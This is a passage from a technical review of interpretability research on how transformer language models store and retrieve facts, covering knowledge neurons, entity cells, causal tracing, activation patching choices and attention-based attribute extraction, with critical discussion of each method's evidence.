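3. For each prompt, keep the units that score above 20% of the highest score.
4. Keep only the units that remain for a large enough share of the prompts. This share starts at 70%, and Dai and colleagues moved it in steps of five points for each relation until its facts had between two and five neurons on average.

The units left at the end are the fact's knowledge neurons. The attribution score of a unit w is

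Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

where w̄ is the unit's normal activation, and P(v) is the probability of the correct answer when the researcher sets the activation to v. The derivative measures how strongly the probability responds to a small change in the activation. At the normal value alone it can be misleading, because the probability may have leveled off there even if the unit matters a great deal. The method, called integrated gradients, therefore adds up the derivative as the activation grows from zero to w̄. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps:

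Attr(w) ≈ (w̄/20) Σ ∂P(kw̄/20)/∂w, for k = 1 to 20

Since the formula varies only one activation, the exact integral equals P(w̄) − P(0). The score is therefore how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if this neuron's activation were set to zero.

Step 4 is meant to remove neurons that respond to the grammar or vocabulary of a single prompt, on the assumption that different prompts for a fact share the same neurons. It also sets the number of neurons in advance, so "two to five neurons per fact" can't be taken as a finding about BERT.

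Across 27,738 facts, the procedure found 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. For (Ireland, capital, Dublin) it found two, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. When Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by activation instead of attribution, even facts with different relations shared 1.92.

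They then changed the activations and measured the probability of the correct answer:

| Units changed | Activation set to zero | Activation doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Units chosen by activation | −1.47% | −1.27% |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 29% takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, and the answer may still rank first. The first column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the units were selected using a score that already favors those whose silencing lowers the probability. The doubling experiment depends less on this selection.

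In a test on text from the web, the neurons attributed to a fact had an average activation of 0.485 when the text contained both the fact's subject and its object, with the object masked, and 0.019 when it contained only the subject. In the subject-only texts, the mask replaced a random word, which may account for part of the difference. The individual examples are more persuasive. The two texts that most activated the neurons for Ireland's capital both called Dublin the capital, while those that activated them least mentioned Dublin and Ireland without saying that Dublin is the capital.

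### Shifting probabilities without changing the answer

If these neurons store a fact, rewriting their values should change it. Dai and colleagues took ten facts for each relation and altered the value of each neuron:

v′ = v − e(old object) + 8 e(new object)

where e is the vector that represents a word at the model's input. The old answer lost first place in 48.5% of cases, and the new one took it in 34.4%. The same change to random units gave 4.7% and 0%. The neurons clearly have some influence on the answer, but about two thirds of the edits failed.

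The method did worse on GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues used it to insert 7,500 false facts, and counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the false object a higher probability than the true one, even if neither ranked first. The false object was already more probable in 22.2% of cases before editing. Knowledge-neuron editing raised this to 28.7%, while Meng and colleagues' own method, ROME, raised it to 100%. On reworded prompts, knowledge-neuron editing raised the rate only from 24.7% to 28.0%. Dai and colleagues designed their method for BERT, so part of the weakness may come from applying it to another type of model. But the method also had weak effects in BERT. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used it to find neurons for grammatical number, and suppressing them overturned at most 5.2% of predictions.

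One possible reason is that a unit can score highly by influencing an answer without storing it. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the attribution score to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 prompts with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons each appeared among the 20 highest-scoring units for at least 16 of the prompts, which is hard to explain if they hold separate facts. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Each score describes the removal of one unit alone, so the scores need not add up to the effect of removing all 20 together. Balogh argues that these neurons adjust a prediction that attention has already supplied. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT are different.

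A model may also have more than one way to retrieve a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only some layers process Merkel's name and gave the other layers hidden states from a run about Bill Gates. They then looked for a set of layers that still produced "German" but would fail to if any layer were removed. For most facts the set contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts had at least one alternative set. Suppressing four neurons would then often leave enough of the computation intact to produce the answer.

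Dai and colleagues searched only the MLP layers, but some of the relevant knowledge may be stored elsewhere. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that both attention and MLP layers store knowledge. It uses a score that requires less computation than integrated gradients, which are impractical for models with millions of neurons.

### Different wording, different neurons

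Because step 4 discards every unit that too few prompts share, the final list can't show how much the prompts disagreed. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured the disagreement before this filter. For each fact in ParaRel they found the neurons for every wording separately and computed

consistency = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

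They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a low threshold, and repeated the analysis with three attribution methods. Under all three, the same 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. The inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b had an average score of about 0.03. Even the consistent facts averaged under 0.2, so most of their neurons were also attributed to them for only one wording.

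Noise in the attribution methods could produce such a result, so Chen and colleagues also tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons they had found. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasing the neurons for one wording scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others (1 is complete success). Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but it damaged the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%, compared with 5% for a single wording.

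Chen and colleagues conclude that for such facts the neurons are specific to the query rather than the fact. They also found that attention affects which neurons respond. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for a query, the neurons for that query became less active, while the activations of neurons for other wordings barely changed. This may help explain why BERT answered reworded questions inconsistently in the behavioral tests, although Chen and colleagues did not test that link.

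### Neurons for an entity

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for neurons that respond to a given subject regardless of what is asked about it. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. The search covered 200 popular people, places and works from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata.

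For each entity they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP activation at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a standardized value z, its distance from the unit's average over 399 general prompts in standard deviations. They then ranked the units by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The top unit, which responds both strongly and steadily, is the candidate cell. The ranking can be unstable, because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity and two values can be close by chance.

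The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B base, a model with 28 layers. For 99% of the entities, the top cell was in the first six layers. To suppress a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. With Barack Obama's cell at −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalized scale, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of test. A factor of −3 reverses a cell's usual output and triples its strength, which is a larger change than silencing the cell. The test therefore shows that the reversed output can block recall of the entity, but not that normal recall depends on the cell.

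In the opposite experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X a hidden state averaged over many entities, and activated a single neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the right answer reached the top five in 63.3% of cases. The rate was 1.8% both with the average state alone and with another entity's neuron. They chose the best activation strength for each entity, so the 63.3% is probably somewhat too high.

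The cells were much less effective in models from other developers:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression (of 200) | Of these, entities that passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron also reduced recall of facts about the control entity. Qwen3-8B had candidate neurons in early layers too, but the interventions worked less well than in Qwen2.5. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities.

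In Qwen2.5, most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to one cell and "Paris" in several scripts led to another, so these cells evidently respond to more than one string of letters. But Madrid shares its cell with Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search looked only at the last token, so some cells may respond to that word as much as to the entity.

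Entity cells differ in kind from knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons by varying the wording of a single fact, while Yona and colleagues looked for entity cells by varying the relation for a single subject. A unit that responds equally to prompts about Trump's origin and his role is a poor candidate for storing either fact. It more likely helps the model identify whom the text is about, so that later layers can supply the facts they store about that person. Yona and colleagues similarly interpret it as an access point to facts spread across the network. Their experiments support this for many popular entities in one model, but do not show where the facts are stored.

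## Locating a fact by causal tracing

Meng and colleagues started by looking for facts in whole hidden states rather than in single neurons, the smallest parts of a model that might hold one. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's information about the subject, puts back one hidden state from an undamaged run, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. It is a form of activation patching, which means copying a state from one run of a model into another.

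### Direct and indirect effects

The idea comes from the theory of cause and effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper from 2001, discusses a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. To find out how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin, researchers would have to withhold the drug but give each patient the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken with it. The resulting change is the indirect effect. A clinical trial can't normally measure this, because researchers would need to observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

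Researchers can avoid this difficulty with a language model because they can run the same input as often as they like. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. After the words "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" a probability of 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man".

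### The three runs

Meng and colleagues applied the same reasoning to facts. They took prompts that the model completes correctly and ran each one in three ways:

1. In the clean run, they gave the model the prompt and saved every hidden state.
2. In the noised run, they added random numbers to the starting vector h(0) of each subject token and left the rest of the prompt alone. The numbers came from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was three times that of the model's token vectors.
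3. In the restored run, they repeated the noised run but overwrote the hidden state at one token and one layer with its clean version. The model then computed everything after that point as usual.

For the correct object o, the two effects are

total effect = P_clean(o) − P_noised(o)

indirect effect = P_restored(o) − P_noised(o)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring a single state raises it again. The third run must be repeated for every state, or 252 times for the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues also repeated the process with ten samples of noise per prompt, so that one unusual sample would not decide the result.

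Hase and colleagues traced the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J. Adding noise to the tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. They then restored the outputs of the MLP layers, ten neighboring layers at a time, and recorded the probability of "Seattle" for each token and each position of the window. To compare facts, they divided the indirect effect, which is the rise in probability from a restoration, by the total effect. For example, a restoration that raised the probability to 0.462 would score (0.462 − 0.001)/0.922, or one half.

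If one restores whole hidden states instead, the architecture alone determines the results at the edges of the grid. Restoring h(0) at "is" changes nothing, because the noise doesn't affect that state. Restoring the last layer's state at "of" always returns the full 0.923, because the model computes its answer from that state. Restoring the last layer's state at "le" has no effect, because no later layer can carry the information to "of". The recovery must therefore shift from the subject's tokens in the lower layers to the final token in the upper ones. The experiment can reveal where this shift happens and whether a few states matter much more than the rest.

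### Averages over 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noised run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Large indirect effects appeared at two sites:

| Restored | Where | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
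| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, centered on layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, centered on layer 32 | 8.0 |

They expected the site at the end of the prompt, since the answer has to arrive there. The discovery was the earlier site, at the last subject token in the middle layers. A single state there brings back almost half of the lost probability, several words before the model has to answer. (An appendix to the paper puts the probability after this restoration at 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points rather than 8.7.)

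The rows for MLP and attention outputs are not directly comparable with the first row, because each output is only one term in the sum that makes up a hidden state. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten layers at once. The 6.6 points are therefore the combined effect of ten layers, and each layer may have little effect on its own.

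Individual facts also differ from the average. When GPT-2 XL names Microsoft as the maker of Windows Media Player, its answer depends on the first word of the product's name and hardly at all on the last. Its answer for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric is likewise determined by "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". Its answer for where Madame de Montesson died looks more like a guess than a memory, because it seems to depend mainly on "Madame".

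The layer with the largest effect also varies from fact to fact. Among 652 facts that Hase and colleagues traced in GPT-J, many had their largest effect in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that the averages suggest. Only 74 of the 652 had effects confined to a few layers, meaning that at most three layers besides the peak reached half of the peak's height.

### The severing test and the hypothesis

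Because a hidden state combines the work of attention and MLPs, its indirect effect does not show which of them matters. Meng and colleagues separated the two with a severing test. They restored a clean state at the last subject token as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noised run. Each later layer then computed

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m*(l)

where m*(l) is the noised MLP output. The clean state could still influence the answer, but only by routes that avoid those MLPs.

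When Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs, restoring clean states in the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring them in higher layers kept most of its effect. Apparently the middle MLPs have to process a clean state from a low layer, whereas a state from a higher layer already contains what those MLPs added. They found no such difference between low and high layers when they froze the attention outputs instead.

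"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that a model retrieves a fact in the MLP modules of a range of middle layers, while processing the last token of the subject's name. On this hypothesis, each of these MLPs receives a vector that identifies the subject and adds some of the subject's properties to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the last token of the prompt.

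Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. They based this partly on a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues, which they cite as showing that exchanging layers changes a transformer's behavior little. Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, so it remained unclear whether layers are interchangeable. Meng and colleagues tested part of their hypothesis by rewriting facts in the weights of a single layer.

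### Carrying a fact and storing it

Causal tracing measures how much restoring a hidden state changes the model's output, so it doesn't directly test the hypothesis about where the model stores facts. For example, restoring h(0) at all four noised tokens of "The Space Needle" would remove the noise and return the full 0.923, but this wouldn't show that the starting vectors store the city. They identify the subject, and the layers above use that information to produce the city. A hidden state in the middle of the network may have a large effect for the same reason.

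The severing test helps here, because a state that still restores the answer without the later MLPs probably contains more than the subject's identity. But that state is a sum of contributions from the layers below, and any of them may have supplied the information. Restoring the answer this way therefore doesn't show that the layer which produced the state stores the fact in its weights, only that the state carries enough information to bring the answer back.

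Restoring MLP outputs gives more direct evidence about which weights store a fact, but it isn't conclusive. An MLP in layer 17 computes its clean output from a clean input, which already includes the contributions of earlier layers, so restoring that output could still raise the probability of "Seattle" even if the MLP only amplified something it received. Hase and colleagues therefore describe causal tracing as a way to find where representations carry factual information during a run. Which weights to edit is a separate question, and they tested fact by fact whether the tracing results were linked to the best choice of weights.

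A state can also be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. Testing whether it is necessary requires removing it from an otherwise clean run. Hase and colleagues did this by setting the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero, five layers at a time, and measuring the share of the original probability that was lost. If two sets of layers can each supply a fact, as Hochman and colleagues found for most facts they examined, restoring either set may recover the answer, while removing only one may have little effect.

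### Noise, windows and probabilities

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied three of the choices involved in causal tracing and found that each affects how localized a fact appears to be.

Zhang and Nanda first compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for another subject. For example, one can replace "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", which has the same number of tokens but a different answer, and then restore states from the Eiffel Tower run. They built 145 pairs of such prompts for GPT-2 XL. When they restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was hard to see with swapped subjects. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on the window size.

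One possible explanation is that noise creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data, so parts of the model stop working normally. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence for this in a grammatical task, where GPT-2 small should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In a clean run, the attention heads that copy the name direct 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads then attend to "John" in the same way. With noise on the second "John" instead, they divide their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). The noise therefore disturbs the mechanism as well as removing information.

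Meng and colleagues had tried other kinds of noise, including uniform noise and noise matched to the spread of real token vectors, and could still trace facts, though the effects were smaller. These tests show that the exact form of the noise is not critical, but they do not resolve concerns about using noise at all. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable subject exists, though they do not call the noise results illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise. Swaps also narrow down the information that has to be restored. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous buildings in European capitals, so swapping one for the other leaves only the information that distinguishes them to restore.

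Zhang and Nanda compared restoring windows of layers with restoring single layers. If each layer contributed independently, restoring several together would have the same effect as the sum of restoring each alone. When they added noise and measured probabilities, as in the original experiment, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40 times the sum of the single-layer effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The peak for single layers, at layer 15, was weak. The excess may arise because a group of layers performs a step that none of them can perform alone, or because restoring several at once keeps noised information from re-entering between them. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and interpreting the result for any window as a joint effect.

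Smaller units show the same pattern. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) analyzed Gemma-2-2B using a substitute network that splits the work of the model's MLPs into hundreds of thousands of features. Changing a selected group of features had a large effect on an answer, but changing just one rarely had much effect, because a concept is spread across several features.

Windows also bias the results near the first and last layers. Hase and colleagues point out that a ten-layer window centered on layer 5 covers layers 1–10, but one centered on layer 1 covers only layers 1–5, because there are no layers below it. This gives layer 5 an advantage over layers 1–4 that is unrelated to the fact. When they used smaller windows, the peaks for many facts moved toward the first and last layers.

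Finally, one can measure recovery as a probability or as a difference between logits, the scores that go into softmax. The logit difference for the Eiffel Tower is

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

Probabilities respond unevenly to changes in these scores. Adding 2 to a word's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.001 to only 0.007, but a probability of 0.20 to 0.65. Measuring by probability therefore gives almost no credit to a state that makes a very unlikely answer somewhat less unlikely, and nearly all the credit to the state that completes the recovery. It can also miss components that work against the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero.

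The choice bears directly on the claim about the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers, added up the effects at the last subject token over all layers, and divided them by the effects at the middle tokens of the name:

| Damage to the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

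When the subject is corrupted with noise and the effect is measured by logit difference, the middle tokens together matter more than the last one. The last token stands out most when the subject is swapped for another and the effect is measured by probability. Zhang and Nanda prefer swapping subjects and measuring logit differences. Using the logit difference weakens the part of the hypothesis about the last token, but swapping subjects does not by itself.

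### Recalled answers and guesses

Meng and colleagues selected facts that the model answered correctly, but as the tests on BERT showed, a correct answer may be a guess. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, checked 1,209 prompts of this kind that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. For 510 of them, the wording of the prompt or the person's name was enough to suggest the answer. In 22 cases the total effect was negative, meaning that adding noise to the subject made the correct answer more likely. Several of these prompts ended in "is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam".

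To trace recall and guessing separately, Saynova and colleagues sorted predictions into four groups:

- Exact recall covers correct answers about well-known subjects that recur in at least five wordings of the question and that neither the name nor the prompt gives away.
- Heuristic answers are consistent answers about invented subjects, such as "Japan" for the citizenship of the fictitious Hirashima Hideyoshi. The model can't have learned these facts.
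- Guesses are answers of the right type about real subjects that do not recur across wordings.
- Generic text consists of Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a fact at all.

They traced 1,000 examples from each group in GPT-2 XL and divided each indirect effect by the size of the total effect, so that confident predictions would not dominate the average. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Guesses and generic text depended mainly on late layers at the last token of the prompt. No site was decisive for heuristic answers, although the last subject token mattered more for them than for generic text. Results for two Llama 2 models support the same conclusions.

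This is good evidence for the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues, because the pattern is clearest when the model is most probably recalling the fact and absent when there is no fact to recall. The results also show that averages can mislead. When Saynova and colleagues mixed recall, heuristics and guesses in equal parts, the average showed the familiar peak, although two thirds of the examples did not show it on their own. A researcher who saw only the average would wrongly attribute the same mechanism to every answer.

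The groups may also differ in how confident the model is, which could explain part of the contrast between recall and guessing. Within the same groups, Saynova and colleagues got different traces for high-probability and low-probability predictions, with larger effects at the last token when the probability was low. The exact-recall group for GPT-2 XL is also narrow, since its 1,322 prompts come from only 191 facts.

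### Other models and spoken prompts

Meng and colleagues also found the early MLP site in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights. In both models, however, attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention might store some of the facts in these models. Alternatively, because these models have fewer layers, they may have to combine the parts of the subject's name within one or two layers.

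*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from four families, using 100 facts that each model could complete. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a larger effect than restoring attention outputs. In Qwen2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their factual knowledge in early attention layers.

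Their severing test did not confirm this. They froze the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, freezing attention removed 8% of the indirect effect and freezing the MLPs removed 84%. The figures for Llama-3.2-1B, which is supposed to work differently, were similar at 11% and 89%. For a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, freezing attention removed none of the indirect effect. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the test, arguing that information can bypass a frozen attention layer.

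They therefore tried a stronger intervention, setting the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for five layers at a time. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing early attention lowered this count substantially in the Qwen models and in Llama-3.2-3B, even though the restoration test had pointed to the MLPs in the Llama model. One of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

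These experiments show that Qwen models need early attention to recall facts, but not that attention stores them. At the token "le", a model can get the information that the preceding word was "Space" only through attention. Without it, the MLPs would have to look up a subject called "le", and recall would fail even if they stored every fact. Restoring clean attention outputs in a noised run would help by supplying the rest of the name. Both findings, and the large effect of freezing the MLPs, would be expected if Qwen's attention assembles the name in a few early layers and its MLPs then retrieve the facts. Choe and colleagues did not rule this out, and they say the cause of the differences between models is unclear.

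Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, asked whether the same mechanism responds to a spoken question. They used SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 further trained on speech, which converts sound into tokens and processes them alongside text. They turned the prompts of Meng and colleagues into synthetic speech, used alignment software to find where the subject was spoken, and added noise to the tokens for that part.

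With written prompts, SpiritLM's traces were nearly identical to those of the original text model. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse, though some remained around the subject in both MLP and attention layers. SpiritLM could answer the spoken questions, so it can evidently retrieve facts from speech, though not necessarily by the same mechanism as from text. The method may also account for some of the difference. A spoken name spans many short sound tokens, and the alignment may miss some of them or include part of the next word. Modica and colleagues also did not divide the effects by the total effect, so a lower probability for the right answer after speech would make the traces look weaker even if the mechanism were the same. They suspect that SpiritLM represents spoken and written words too differently to make full use of what the text model learned when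 it is prompted with speech, but their data are not enough to establish the cause.

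## Following a fact from the subject's name to the answer

Causal tracing identifies hidden states that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show how information travels between them. In the Space Needle prompt, the model has the subject's full name at "le" and must produce "Seattle" five tokens later, at "of". Geva and colleagues studied the steps between these two points by blocking connections between tokens and removing the output of parts of the network. They describe recall in three stages. Early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state at the last subject token. Information about the relation then reaches the final token. Finally, attention in later layers selects the attribute that fits the relation and moves it to the final token.

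### Blocking attention between tokens

Replacing a token's attention score with minus infinity makes softmax give that token a weight of zero, so nothing passes from it at that layer. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. They blocked the final token from attending to the subject's tokens for nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it had completed correctly.

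Cutting the final token off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%, and this drop occurred in lower layers. The final token therefore takes in the relation first and then the subject, and this order was the same whichever came earlier in the sentence.

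Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once because information may already have crossed between two tokens in a layer below the blocked ones. The choice of prompts is a more serious concern. The prompts came from the collection of facts that Meng and colleagues used, and Saynova and colleagues showed that a model can guess many of those facts, so the averages probably mix recall with guessing.

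### Adding attributes to the subject

Because the hidden state at "le" cannot depend on the words after it, a model that retrieves facts there has to retrieve many at once. To test this, Geva and colleagues treated the hidden state at the last subject token as if it came from the final layer, converted it into word scores, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

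Geva and colleagues then computed an attributes rate, the share of the 50 words that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The rate rose from layer to layer and reached nearly 50% in the upper layers, far above the rate at other tokens. When they averaged the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, the rate was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

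To find out which part of the network adds these words, they set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLP outputs lowered the attributes rate by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Using the same measure, Choe and colleagues found that early attention matters more in Qwen models.

A high attributes rate shows that the hidden state contains words related to the subject, but not necessarily facts about it. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Converting a hidden state into word scores is less reliable in early layers, so part of the rise in the rate across layers may come from the method. Geva and colleagues think this can't explain the whole rise, because the rate kept increasing in the last few layers, where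 the conversion works better.

### Extracting one attribute

The prediction at the final token requires only one of these attributes. Geva and colleagues converted each attention output at the final token into word scores and checked whether the top word was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When they blocked attention from the final token to the subject, the attention figure fell to 30.2%. Blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it almost as much, to 31.5%.

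Attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. When it extracted an answer, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's hidden state, but first in the attention output. Extraction still depended on the earlier enrichment, and its rate fell by up to half when attention received the subject's hidden states from early layers instead.

Some of the information may come from the attention layers' weights. For 30.2% of the extracted answers in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network, and the most active heads contained hundreds of them. This evidence is approximate because the calculation applies the weights to the tokens' starting vectors rather than to the hidden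 states a head normally receives. It still counts against the idea that only MLP layers store facts.

### A nearly linear step

The route from the subject to the answer runs through many nonlinear layers, but for some relations the whole computation behaves almost like a single matrix. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, wrote x for the hidden state at the last subject token in some middle layer and y for the final hidden state that produces the answer. For a fixed relation, such as "plays the instrument", y is a function F of x. Near a known example x₀, calculus gives the approximation

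F(x) ≈ F(x₀) + W(x − x₀) = Wx + b

where W is the matrix of derivatives ∂y/∂x and b = F(x₀) − Wx₀. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of the relation and multiplied W by a constant, because the approximation underestimated how much y changes. They then applied the result to new subjects.

They tested 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, and used only facts that the model got right. For almost half of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the full model for more than 60% of subjects, but it failed almost completely for others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of these answers. The linear map worked worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. These relations have far more possible answers than "plays the instrument", so they are harder both to guess and to approximate.

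A map can predict a model's answer without describing how the model gets it, so Hernandez and colleagues also ran it backwards. To make GPT-J give "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, they took the final state y′ from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens and changed the state for Miles Davis by

Δx = W⁻¹(y′ − y)

using a simplified inverse of W that ignores its weakest directions. If the map is a good description, the model should now answer "guitar". Across relations, success in this test correlated strongly with how well the map predicted ordinary answers (0.84). However, Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the form of the inverse separately for each relation to get the best results.

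The map can also recover facts that the model does not output. In almost 12,000 prompts, Hernandez and colleagues stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the fact. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in only 2% of cases. When they applied the linear map for the relation to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. So in many of these cases, the model had still retrieved the fact at the subject's name despite the misleading text.

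### Contributions that add up

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines the individual attention heads that produce the answer at the final token. The final hidden state is the sum of what each part of the network has added, and a word's score is approximately a linear function of that state, so researchers can calculate how much each part adds to the score of "Italy". Because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, they can also calculate how much of the head's contribution came from the subject and how much from the relation.

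In Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution to prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of":

- Subject heads draw on "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads draw on "country" and raise many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads draw on both. One of them added 0.96 to the score of "Italy" from the subject's tokens and 0.30 from those of the relation.
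- MLP layers at the final token raise many countries without favoring the correct one.

"Italy" ranks first because it is both a country and connected with the Colosseum. "Albania", which came second, is only a country, and "Rome", which came third, is only connected with the Colosseum. Subject heads also raise the scores of attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan comes from.

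Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a network that recognizes multiples of 6. It could add 1 if a number is even, add 1 if the number is divisible by 3, and always subtract 1.5. Only multiples of 6 then score above zero, although no part of the network tests for divisibility by 6.

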